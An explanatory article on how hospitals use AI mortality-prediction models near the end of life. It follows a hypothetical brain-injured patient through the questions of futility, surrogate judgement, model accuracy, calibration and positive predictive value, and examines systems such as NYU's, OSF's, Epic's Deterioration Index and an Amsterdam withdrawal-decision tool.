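# AI mortality prediction and the withdrawal of life support in hospitals

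## What is withdrawn, who decides, and what does the model predict?

Hospitals use mortality-prediction models to find patients who may be close to death. Such a model is a formula or machine-learning system that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of death within a stated period. In most documented uses, a high estimate prompts a conversation or a referral for palliative care. Doctors and relatives can also see the estimate when they are deciding whether to continue life support. In an intensive care unit (ICU), death most often follows a decision to withdraw treatment, according to *Intensive End-of-Life Care* (2025), an account of how one centre implemented a Canadian guideline on withdrawal.

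Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is 74. Four days ago she fell down the stairs and suffered a severe brain injury. She is unconscious, a ventilator breathes for her, and a drug infusion maintains her blood pressure. She left no written instructions. Her husband and daughter are at the hospital, and its software estimates her risk of dying before discharge at 85%.

### Stopping, not starting, and trying for a while

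Ruth's doctors would be withdrawing life support if they switched off her ventilator, expecting her to die, and withholding it if her kidneys failed and they decided against dialysis. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) also counts a decision not to step up an existing treatment as withholding. It reports that most intensive care doctors, ethicists and medical organisations see no moral difference between withdrawing and withholding, although doctors find withdrawing more disturbing.

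Sviri and colleagues cite a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 21 European countries, in which doctors withheld treatment from 15.0% and withdrew it from 12.2%. Within 30 days, 53.1% of the patients whose treatment was withheld had died, compared with 93.1% of those whose treatment was withdrawn. Some of that gap may reflect how sick the patients already were. Still, nearly half of the patients whose treatment was withheld were alive after 30 days, so limiting treatment does not always mean deciding that the patient will die.

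A do-not-resuscitate order is narrower. Under it, staff do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation if Ruth's heart stops, but the ventilator and all her other treatment are meant to continue. Sviri and colleagues warn that in practice "do not resuscitate" occasionally turns into "do not care", and staff avoid patients who need more attention.

Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress, and Ruth could receive it today while on the ventilator. *Intensive Care in Patients with Solid Tumours* (2026), a framework for treating critically ill people with cancer, cautions against presenting palliative care as the opposite of intensive care. Hospice is care for people who will probably die soon, and it usually replaces treatment meant to prolong life. Ruth might enter hospice if she came off the ventilator and kept breathing for days or weeks. Readers of studies on prediction models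 need to distinguish palliative care from hospice, because a model can increase palliative care referrals without leading anyone to stop treatment.

On day four, Ruth's family and doctors can agree on a time-limited trial instead of choosing between treatment without end and no treatment. *The ICU Care Plan* (Mortenson, McCartney and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a joint plan to use life-sustaining treatment for a defined period, then use the patient's response to help decide whether to continue towards recovery or turn to comfort alone. The team worked with 28 older adults, experienced surrogates and ICU physicians to design a paper form that the family and clinicians fill in together. The form sets out what the next step would be if the patient improves, stays the same or gets worse.

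There is also a statistical reason for the trial. *Admission to intensive care*, a discussion of ICU admission for the very old, points out that predictions become more stable once doctors have watched a patient respond to treatment. How long to wait is less clear. Sviri and colleagues report that researchers found periods of heightened uncertainty during the first seven days in patients aged 80 or over, and that the length of these periods depended on frailty, severity of illness and the organ support in use. An estimate from Ruth's fourth day may therefore deserve less trust than one from her tenth.

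### Who speaks for the patient

Ruth cannot take part in any of this, so the doctors turn to a surrogate, here her husband. His job is to give the answer that Ruth would have given, a standard known as substituted judgement. If nobody knows what she would have wanted, the standard becomes her best interests. (Who has the legal authority to withdraw treatment over a family's objection varies from place to place.)

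Surrogates often misjudge what the patient would want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate at one-third to one-half of cases, although one of the studies cited for that range tested whether relatives could predict consent to research, not to treatment. The lower end of that range is better documented. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which patients answered questions about hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 19,526 pairs of answers. Those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. Several studies found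 physicians even less accurate.

Prince and colleagues go further in one passage, calling surrogates no more reliable than chance. That overstates the evidence, since random guessing would get a yes-or-no question right only half the time.

Relatives may also overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed survey answers from 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. Wishes can also change. In a study that Sviri and colleagues cite, more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation at least once in a year.

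### What "futile" can mean

Suppose a doctor tells Ruth's husband that further treatment would be futile. In the strictest sense this is false, because Ruth's ventilator is moving air in and out of her lungs as intended. Treatment is physiologically futile when it cannot produce its intended effect on the body. *Medical futility and its challenges* (Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri, 2016), a review of 89 articles, gives the example of an antibiotic used against a viral infection. Sviri and colleagues would keep "futile" for that narrow sense and call other disputed treatment "potentially inappropriate", meaning that it might achieve what the patient wants but doctors see competing reasons against giving it.

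The doctor more likely has a quantitative idea in mind, that the chance or size of the benefit is too small. In the best-known version, the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and his co-authors proposed in 1990 that doctors regard a treatment as futile if it has been useless in the last 100 cases. Such a run of failures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a treatment that works in 3% of patients would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. Prince and colleagues also regard any such cut-off, whether 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, as arbitrary, because a patient whose only alternative is certain death may reasonably want to take a very small chance.

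Ruth is far from those cut-offs anyway, since an 85% risk of death leaves her a 15% chance of leaving hospital alive. The benefit of a treatment is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, but the model estimates only the risk for patients given the same care as past patients. Without the ventilator, Ruth would almost certainly die now. If the estimate is right, her treatment therefore raises her chance of leaving hospital alive from almost zero to roughly 15%.

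Whether she would want those years is a qualitative question. On this view, treatment is qualitatively futile if it works but leaves the patient in too poor a state. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery that successfully clears a blocked bowel in someone who is permanently unconscious. This judgement can go against treatment when the risk of death is only 5%, or in favour of it when the risk is 95%, because it depends on what state the patient would survive in and who decides whether that state is acceptable, which a probability of death doesn't include.

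Rationing is a separate reason for withdrawing life support. Another patient may need Ruth's bed, or the hospital may judge her care too expensive for its likely benefit. A survival estimate can inform this comparison, but somebody must first decide how much a chance of survival should count against cost, fairness or another person's need. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the real reason is that it takes too much money or too many resources. A family that hears "futile" then believes nothing can be done and has no reason to ask about another hospital.

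Because nobody has settled these disagreements, some institutions define futility by procedure. The American Medical Association recommends a five-step process for resolving disputes. If that fails, the case goes to an ethics committee, then to a possible transfer elsewhere, and finally treatment may stop. Critics quoted in the futility literature object that a committee may only move the decision from one set of doctors to another, without criteria or outside review. Giving the committee a predicted 85% chance of death does not supply those criteria. Prince and colleagues, who are generally hopeful about AI in these disputes, agree that machine learning cannot itself determine an ethically acceptable threshold.

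### How a mortality model is built

Developers start with records of patients whose outcomes are known. *Prediction of in-hospital mortality in patients on mechanical ventilation* (2020) used 785 adults with moderate to severe head injuries at one trauma centre, of whom 204 died. Its label, the outcome the model learns to predict, was death in hospital. *Prediction of Early TBI Mortality Using a Machine Learning Approach* (2020), a study of traumatic brain injury (TBI) in São Paulo, used death within 14 days instead. Under that label, a patient who died in hospital on day 20 would count as a survivor.

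The São Paulo researchers' inputs were age, sex, pupil reaction, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for eye, speech and movement responses), low oxygen or blood pressure, scan findings and laboratory results. The trauma centre's variables also included blood transfusion and treatment to prevent clots. Those two partly record what doctors did, so a model that uses them bases its predictions on patients' care as well as their condition.

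A training procedure then finds the weights that best fit the known outcomes. In logistic regression, the standard statistical method, the model multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of about 1.73 gives Ruth's 85%. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of them, which lets it capture more complicated patterns. The extra layers do not always help, and at the trauma centre logistic regression did slightly better than the network.

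Developers have to test the model on patients who were not in its training data. Rau, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality prediction in patients with isolated moderate and severe traumatic brain injury*, trained their models on 1,734 patients and tested them on another 325. Simple accuracy is a poor guide here because 293 of those 325 patients survived, so a program that predicted survival for everybody would have been right 90% of the time.

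Researchers therefore report other measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted death rates match observed ones; if a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk die. Positive predictive value is the share of patients flagged as likely to die who do die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a programming error halved every patient's estimated risk, the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but Ruth's husband would hear 42.5% instead of 85%.

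The model outputs a probability of death, and the hospital sets the threshold at which that probability triggers an action, such as an alert to the palliative care team at 70%. A lower threshold flags more of the patients who will die, but also more who will not. Where to set it depends on what the alert leads to, since an unnecessary conversation does far less harm than an unnecessary withdrawal of life support.

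ICUs have long used severity scores that a clinician could add up on paper, without machine learning. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), from 1985, gives points for the worst values of 12 physiological measurements in the first 24 hours, plus points for age and chronic illness. The original SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. Its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to forecast death, though higher totals are associated with higher mortality.

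A machine-learning model running on electronic records can use hundreds of variables, including laboratory trends, old diagnoses and the text of notes, and can update its estimate automatically. Because these variables interact, doctors often cannot tell which ones produced the estimate, whereas they can easily see which organs contributed points to a SOFA score.

In Kusterbeck's *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (2025), a trade-press article, the Columbia anaesthesiologist May Hua remarks that existing ICU scores routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% to 90%, and that this does not really change whether a family wants withdrawal. This is one doctor's experience rather than a measurement, but it gives reason to question the assumption that a computer's estimate must determine the decision.

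### Death, recovery, wishes and habit

The models discussed so far predict death, but Ruth's family may care more about whether she would wake up and what she could do then. Predicting that is called neurological prognostication, and it needs different labels. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients* (2024), a comparison of two Dutch trauma centres, cites an earlier study in which about 30% of patients with brain injuries could not live independently after four months. The two best-known brain-injury models, IMPACT and CRASH, predict more than survival, but they sort outcomes into only a few broad groups, and the Dutch researchers consider them impractical at the bedside.

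Recovery is particularly hard to judge early. Sedation and unstable vital signs limit early neurological examinations, yet discussions about withdrawal often take place within days, according to UPMC, the Pittsburgh medical centre. NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months could spend at least eight hours a day independently by 24 months. A model trained on three-month outcomes would have classed these patients' outcomes as bad.

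A system can also predict what the patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very crude rule, which assumed that a person wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise does not. It matched patients' stated preferences in 78.5% of cases, against 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average. The rule used no information about any individual, so the result is better evidence that relatives' knowledge added little than that prediction works well.

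The obvious objection is that it predicts what people in general want. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalised version, trained on material written by or about the patient. Prince and colleagues describe this version as still hypothetical. Even a perfect one would not help the doctors estimate Ruth's chance of survival.

Finally, a system can predict what other doctors would do. Ayham Alkhachroum, a neurologist at the University of Miami, and his colleagues trained models on 155,639 patients with severe brain injuries to predict whether doctors would withdraw life support. Doctors had withdrawn it from 32,385 of them, at a median of 46.4 hours. Age, the coma score and how often the patient's hospital withdrew life support in general were among the strongest predictors. Alkhachroum told Kusterbeck that the models "predict what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen",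 and that nobody should use them to decide individual cases. He sees them as a way for hospitals to examine their own habits.

On a screen, his kind of estimate would look just like Ruth's 85%. But it would mean that doctors usually withdraw life support from patients like her, and it could change if she were moved to a hospital across town, even if her brain stayed the same.

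## Which models do hospitals use near the end of life?

Hospitals use these models mainly to prompt conversations and to call for emergency help. At NYU Langone Health in New York and OSF HealthCare in Illinois, a high predicted risk of death signals that staff should ask the patient about their wishes soon. At 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey, a high score on a different kind of model brings a team to the bedside to try to keep the patient alive. None of these systems triggers the withdrawal of life support. Researchers in Amsterdam used invented cases to build software for that decision, and they report no use with real patients.

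It is much harder to find out whether a score has ever helped persuade a doctor to withdraw life support. Suppose Ruth's doctor sees the 85% in the morning and recommends taking her off the ventilator that afternoon. The doctor would probably record a severe brain injury, a poor outlook and the family's agreement in Ruth's notes. A later reader could not tell whether the number had changed the doctor's mind, confirmed what she already thought or made no difference. When hospitals describe their own systems, they explain who receives an alert but say little about how people use the number afterwards.

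### From research to the ward

Most models in the research literature have not been used or evaluated in patient care. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies published between 2015 and 2026, 51 of which predicted death or survival. In 80 of the studies, researchers built a model and tested it only on data from the same source. In another 20, they tested it on outside data or at several sites. In the remaining 21, clinicians used the model, or researchers evaluated it, during real care.

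Those 21 are studies rather than hospitals, and they include trials and pilots as well as lasting services. The count also misses some routine use, because Zaidi and colleagues included only peer-reviewed research on palliative care. A hospital that uses a score supplied with its records software but has never published a paper about it would not appear.

### Scores that prompt a conversation

*Supporting Acute Advance Care Planning with Precise, Timely Mortality Risk Predictions* (Wang, Major and colleagues, 2021) describes the system at NYU Langone. The developers used records of nearly 129,000 adult hospital stays over three years to build a model that predicts the risk of death within two months of admission. The software calculates this risk for each new patient and, if it is high, alerts the attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for the patient) and the rest of the care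 team. The alert prompts advance care planning, in which the patient discusses what treatment they would want or refuse if they became too ill to say.

About 71% of physicians agreed with the model's assessment. Patients usually had better outcomes when physicians disagreed with it, which suggests that the physicians had information the model lacked. Those patients may also have been closer to the threshold. Staff recorded at least one planning note in 65% of admissions, but they would have held some of those planning conversations without the alert.

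OSF HealthCare's model covers a slightly different period, from 5 to 90 days after the start of a hospital stay. The organisation wanted to leave clinicians enough time for the conversation while keeping the danger close enough to feel urgent, according to its article *OSF Innovation develops AI mortality predictor*. The model needs only 13 inputs, all derived from data that hospitals commonly hold. Clinicians see which factors contributed to each prediction and by how much.

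The developers tested the model on more than 75,000 hospital stays. About 1 in 12 patients died within the window. At a threshold that identified more than half of these deaths, about 1 in 4 flagged patients died within the window. Out of 1,200 patients, about 100 would die within the window. The model would flag a little over 200 patients, of whom just over 50 would die within the window and roughly 150 would not.

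The 1 in 4 figure is reasonable for prompting a conversation about care but would be a very poor basis for stopping treatment. A patient who lives another five years loses little by having told a doctor what they would refuse, and OSF wants every patient to have a care plan anyway.

OSF also compared the model's performance across sex, race, ethnicity, social disadvantage and rural or urban location. It found few significant differences, and none appeared in both of the periods it examined. Such thorough checks are unusual; Zaidi and colleagues judged that only 8 of the 121 studies they reviewed had fully addressed whether a model performs equally well for different groups. Jonathan Handler, who led the OSF team, still limits his claim to similar health systems because the training data came from a Midwestern population.

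OSF says it has already put the system into use and next hopes to study how often the predictions lead to conversations. Its announcement is undated and the NYU paper is five years old, so neither is good evidence that the system still runs as described in 2026. A hospital can change the threshold, retrain the model or turn it off without publishing anything.

Both systems can still affect life support indirectly. If Ruth had come into hospital with heart failure two years earlier, an alert might have led a doctor to ask her about ventilators, and her answer would now be in her notes. Her family might then agree to withdraw life support because of her own stated wishes, although the score would have affected when she was asked about them.

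### A score used for rescue

The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) comes with Epic's records software, one of the most widely used systems in American hospitals. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, calls it the most frequently used system of its kind but adds that its efficacy "remains unproven". The index runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the risk of any of four events: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. A score is therefore not a percentage chance of death, though it is easily mistaken for one. Staff decide when to call the team or transfer a patient, so the index partly predicts what a hospital will do.

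Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes how the New Jersey hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI). Every 15 minutes the software recalculates each patient's score from 31 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. If the score is above 60, the software puts the patient in the red band and sends a notification to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. It does not send the notification if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has set off a similar alert in the past six hours.

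Ruth would therefore never trigger a rescue alert. The software sends none for her now because she is in intensive care, and it would send none if her family and doctors chose comfort care. A person has to make and record that choice before the software stops alerts on those grounds.

The health system's researchers published their evaluation in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients and compared death rates before and after the 11 hospitals introduced the alerts. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of high-risk stays in which staff called the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

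A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts drove the improvement, though Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. Other changes over the same period, such as better staffing or treatment, would also show up in the later figure. The odds of death (the number of patients who die for each one who survives) fell by about 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so part of the raw improvement probably came from treating patients who were less sick.

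Adjustment may not account for everything. Staff who know that a score is being watched may measure vital signs more often, which gives a patient's score more chances to cross 60 briefly. If that brought milder cases into the high-risk group, the group's death rate would fall even if the alerts saved nobody. A count of deaths in hospital also leaves out patients who die at home or in a hospice after discharge.

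Even if the improvement is real, the index may account for only part of it. The hospitals also trained their staff, refined the timing of alerts and connected the alerts directly to the response teams. The researchers attribute the benefit to the index and these changes together, and Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said it came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

Stanford University Hospital used the same index, with an alert threshold of 65, and researchers there had a better way to isolate the alert's effect. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used regression discontinuity. A patient who scores 66 is probably about as sick as one who scores 64, but only the first sets off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is likely to come from the alert and what staff did in response. The study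 included 9,938 patients from January 2021 to November 2022, and their measured characteristics did not change suddenly at the threshold.

The Stanford study found that the alert was associated with significantly fewer escalations of care. This result applies most directly to patients with scores near 65. It supports the idea that the index can help staff act sooner, but it doesn't confirm the drop in mortality that RWJBarnabas reported, because fewer escalations do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

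Stronger evidence that an early-warning system can save lives comes from a different product. In a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use or not use an algorithm that analyses nurses' notes in real time. Across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. This result can't be assumed to apply to Epic's index, which uses different inputs. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early-warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and found that Epic's was among the least accurate.

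Outside researchers have also had trouble examining how the index works. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, which compared it with a rival model in 2021, noted that Epic had not publicly shared details of its structure, parameters or training. Later accounts identify it as a form of logistic regression with 31 inputs, but a doctor can't tell from that description how much weight each input carries.

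### The Amsterdam system

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the decision facing Ruth's family. Dutch law allows doctors to withdraw treatment they consider futile, but there is no uniform definition of futility, so intensive care teams may judge the same case differently. The researchers wanted to find out what intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals base the decision on, and to show each doctor how colleagues would probably decide.

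Thoral and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment, a method economists developed to work out what people value from the options they pick. They decided against training a model on old hospital records, the approach Alkhachroum's group took with brain injuries, partly because existing intensive care datasets leave out many of the things doctors consider and partly because the best-performing models are often hard to understand.

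Doctors from both hospitals and specialists in choice modelling first chose twelve criteria in a series of meetings between May 2022 and August 2023. Six describe the patient's situation: age, frailty on admission, life expectancy before this illness, how much they are suffering, whether they are deteriorating or merely failing to improve, and how much longer they are likely to need intensive care. Five are forecasts of lasting damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and digestive system. The last is whether the patient or family would probably find the expected physical disabilities acceptable.

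Software then combined different levels of these criteria into hypothetical patients, and the team removed combinations that made no medical sense. After a pilot with 23 doctors, they replaced the short stories about each patient with a plain form listing the criteria. They invited 75 doctors to the final experiment, and 36 took part (26 intensive care specialists and 10 fellows still training in the field). Each read 25 cases and chose whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it, for a total of 900 decisions.

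They fitted a multinomial logit to those decisions, which is logistic regression for a choice among more than two options. The model gives continuing a score, C, and the one-week trial a score, T. Withdrawal is the reference point, with a score fixed at zero. The largest terms are:

C = 7.28 − 1.85 × age − 3.28 × values + …

T = 3.55 − 0.97 × age − 1.94 × values + …

Here "age" counts steps from 0 to 3, for patients of 40, 55, 70 and 85. "Values" is 0 if the expected disabilities are possibly acceptable to the patient or family, and 1 if they are most likely unacceptable. The other ten criteria add or subtract smaller amounts per step. The model then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

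share continuing = eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵀ + 1)

share choosing a trial = eᵀ / (eᶜ + eᵀ + 1)

share withdrawing = 1 / (eᶜ + eᵀ + 1)

Suppose Ruth's doctor fills in the form. The doctor enters her age as 70, the nearest level. Before her fall, Ruth was slightly frail but had a life expectancy of more than five years. She is not improving, her suffering is limited, and she will probably need a couple more weeks of intensive care. If she survives, the doctor expects severe disability and a feeding tube but no lasting harm to her heart, lungs or kidneys. Her husband thinks she might accept that. With the published weights, C is about 2.55 and T is about 1.35. The model predicts that 72% of doctors would continue, 22% would try another week and 6% would withdraw.

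If Ruth's husband instead says that she would most likely find such a life unacceptable, the predicted share of doctors who would withdraw life support rises from 6% to 49%. Age also affects the prediction. If Ruth were 85 and the answer about her values stayed the same as in the original case, the share would be 22%.

The model predicts the share of doctors who would withdraw life support, which in Ruth's case is 6%. It doesn't use the 85% risk of death shown on the hospital's other screen. None of its twelve criteria is the patient's chance of surviving, and the five forecasts of lasting damage describe life after intensive care, so they apply only if the patient survives. The model was also built without data on real patients' outcomes. The 6% would therefore be the same whether Ruth's chance of leaving hospital alive were 15% or 60%, provided the doctor's answers on the form did not change.

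The doctor also has to enter how disabled Ruth is likely to be. This is the hardest part of the prognosis, especially four days after a brain injury. If the doctor's estimate is too pessimistic, the software will still accurately report how colleagues would respond to it. Ruth's family might then hear that most specialists agree, although no other specialist has examined her.

The doctor sees the predicted percentages on the screen, with colours showing how strongly each answer points towards continuing (green) or withdrawing (red) treatment. In Thoral and colleagues' example, the prediction is that only 9% of doctors would continue treatment. This percentage comes from a formula fitted to 36 people's answers about other, invented patients, not from a poll of doctors about that patient.

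The formula fits those answers only moderately well. Thoral and colleagues call the fit good, with a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25, a measure of improvement over guessing. Their reported figures imply that the formula typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option the doctor chose, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options. They measured the fit on the same decisions they used to develop the formula, which usually makes the fit look better than it would on new cases.

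The experiment was still informative about the doctors, who gave no significant weight to how much longer a patient was likely to stay in intensive care, even though colleagues had suggested beforehand that it would matter. Thoral and colleagues suspect this is because doctors know how unreliable such estimates are. The fellows gave significantly more weight to frailty than the specialists did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two hospitals. A department could discuss findings like these without using the software on a patient.

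The case for using the system at the bedside is that a doctor inclined to withdraw life support would learn that most colleagues would not, and might ask why. Thoral and colleagues also argue that it makes an intuitive judgement visible, because the doctor can see which answers count most. They acknowledge that it could reinforce majority opinion, and they try to limit this by showing percentages rather than a recommendation. It is unclear how much that helps, since a doctor who sees 9% in favour of continuing can tell what the majority recommends.

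Most doctors may not share the public's view either. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the public was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. They recommend testing the model with the public and with former patients. They also list influences the model omits, including religious belief, pressure on beds, earlier meetings with the family and the particular disease. Each case described a single moment, while real doctors reconsider as they see how a patient responds.

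The paper describes how the team built the system but does not test what happens when doctors use it with patients. The researchers had earlier applied the same method to intensive care admission for people with COVID-19 and to surgery for newborns with a severe bowel disease. Four of the paper's eleven authors have ties to Councyl, the company that developed the technology: one owns it, one co-founded it and two work there.

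### Predicting the patient's own wishes

In Ruth's case, the answer about her values changed the result of the Amsterdam form more than any other single step. The doctor would have to get that answer from her husband, and surrogates are often wrong about what a patient wants. A tool that predicted an incapacitated patient's wishes more accurately than a surrogate could therefore affect whether treatment continued.

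A population-based predictor would estimate what Ruth wants from the stated preferences of people who resemble her in age, health and background. The personalised version, which Earp and colleagues proposed and Prince and colleagues still class as hypothetical in 2026, would learn from her own messages, writing and past medical choices. It might detect something unusual about Ruth that a survey would miss, such as a religious conviction or a fear of hospitals. But most people have written very little about ventilators, and what they said about a relative's illness ten years ago may be a poor guide to what they want now.

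Either version would be hard to test. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want in an imagined coma and check whether the tool guesses their answers, as they have done with surrogates, but they can't ask Ruth. If she recovered and said she was glad to be alive, that wouldn't prove what she would have chosen on day four, and if her doctors withdrew treatment, nobody could ask her.

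## How accurate is a prediction of death for one patient?

Researchers can test a prediction of death more directly than a prediction of someone's wishes. They count who has died by the end of the prediction period, although withdrawing life support from some patients distorts the count. Developers usually report the result as an AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Ruth's family instead need to know how often patients with a score like hers die.

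### Why most flagged patients can survive

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 admissions to its ordinary wards, and 200 of the patients (2%) die there. This rate is realistic. HealthExec's *How AI helps health systems predict in-hospital mortality* quotes Duke University researchers who put the American rate at about 2%, and *A Real-Time Early Warning System for Monitoring Inpatient Mortality Risk* reports that 2.3% of patients died across 54,246 admissions to two hospitals.

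Suppose also that the model has a sensitivity of 60% (it flags 60% of the patients who will die) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of the survivors alone). It then flags 120 of the 200 patients who die. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 survivors, which is another 490 people. Of the 610 flagged patients, 120 die, so the positive predictive value is about 20%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × death rate) / (sensitivity × death rate + (1 − specificity) × survival rate)

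= (0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.20

A model with this sensitivity and specificity could have an excellent AUROC, about 0.91 if the scores of patients who die and patients who survive follow two bell curves of equal width. But the AUROC compares one patient who died with one who survived, so it doesn't account for the relative sizes of the two groups. This ward has 49 survivors for every death, so even a small error rate among survivors produces many false flags.

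The same model's flags would be correct much more often among sicker patients. If 20% of those patients died and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 75% of its flags would be correct.

Real models show the same pattern. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, a 2018 study, reported AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 at two American hospitals for predictions made 24 hours after admission. Yet staff acting on the predictions would have had to investigate 7.4 patients at one hospital and 8.0 at the other for each death correctly predicted, so about one flagged patient in eight died. The older statistical score used for comparison would have required roughly twice as many investigations.

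### Offering a conversation and stopping a ventilator

Now suppose an intensive care unit treats 1,000 patients, of whom 20% die despite continued treatment. The hospital sets a much higher threshold, at which the model has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%. The model flags 60 of the 200 patients who die and 8 of the 800 who survive.

| | Ordinary wards | Intensive care unit |
|---|---|---|
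| Patients | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who die | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who survive | 490 | 8 |
| Deaths without a flag | 80 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 88% |

The intensive care model has an AUROC of about 0.90 under the same bell-curve assumption, almost identical to the ward model's. Its flags are more often correct because a larger share of intensive care patients die and because the hospital chose a stricter threshold.

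On the wards, four out of five flags are wrong, but a wrong flag leads only to a conversation, as at OSF HealthCare. That conversation takes staff time and may upset the patient. If the hospital only wants to prompt conversations, it may worry more about the 80 patients who die without a flag, and lower the threshold to flag more of them.

In the intensive care unit, only about one in eight of the model's predictions of death is wrong. But if doctors withdrew life support from all 68 patients the model flagged, eight people who would have survived would die. Doctors could not use the score to identify those eight, because all 68 patients are above the same threshold.

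Statisticians have a way to express this difference. Someone who acts only when the risk of death is at least p is in effect treating one mistaken action as p / (1 − p) times as bad as one correct action is good. At a threshold of 20%, a mistake counts for a quarter of a success. At 90% it counts for nine. The net benefit of acting on a model's flags is then:

net benefit = (correct flags − wrong flags × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients

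If a wrongful withdrawal is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the total for the intensive care unit is 60 − 8 × 9 = −12, or a small net harm per patient. With a weight of five instead of nine, the total would be positive. Many people would choose a weight far above nine, since a correct withdrawal spares a dying patient some days of treatment and a mistaken one kills someone who would have survived. The weight can't be calculated from the statistics, and it differs between patients, because some would hate those extra days and others would want all of them.

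The hospital could raise the threshold until the model made no mistakes in testing, but that would leave very few flagged patients for estimating its error rate. Suppose all 60 patients flagged at the stricter threshold died. If the true error rate were 5%, this would still happen about one time in twenty.

### Does 85% mean 85%?

Ruth's estimated 85% risk of death is trustworthy only if about 85 out of 100 patients given the same estimate die. Checking this requires many patients with predictions near 85%, and most hospital populations contain few of them. A model can therefore be accurate overall but unreliable in the range that matters for decisions to withdraw life support.

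*Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* (Parikh, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a model that the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics introduced in 2018 to predict death within 180 days from 559 items in the patient's record. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall and ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across cancer types. Its calibration was poor for predicted risks of 40% or more, and the researchers warned against relying on the absolute percentages.

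Many studies never check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission*, a September 2026 study of emergency patients, cites a review which found that researchers testing early-warning scores reported how well the scores ranked patients by risk far more often than they reported calibration.

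*Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies of models that predict death within a year or less. AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, and six of the studies reported no other measure of performance. Only four of the 15 reported a positive predictive value. The median was 52%, so in a typical study among those four, about half of the patients flagged as likely to die survived the period.

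Lu and colleagues judged 12 of the 15 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias, often because of small samples or incomplete reporting, and concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use. Their search ended in October 2020, so their conclusion applies to earlier models. But the more recent review by Zaidi and colleagues found that most researchers had tested their models only on data from the same source they had used to build them.

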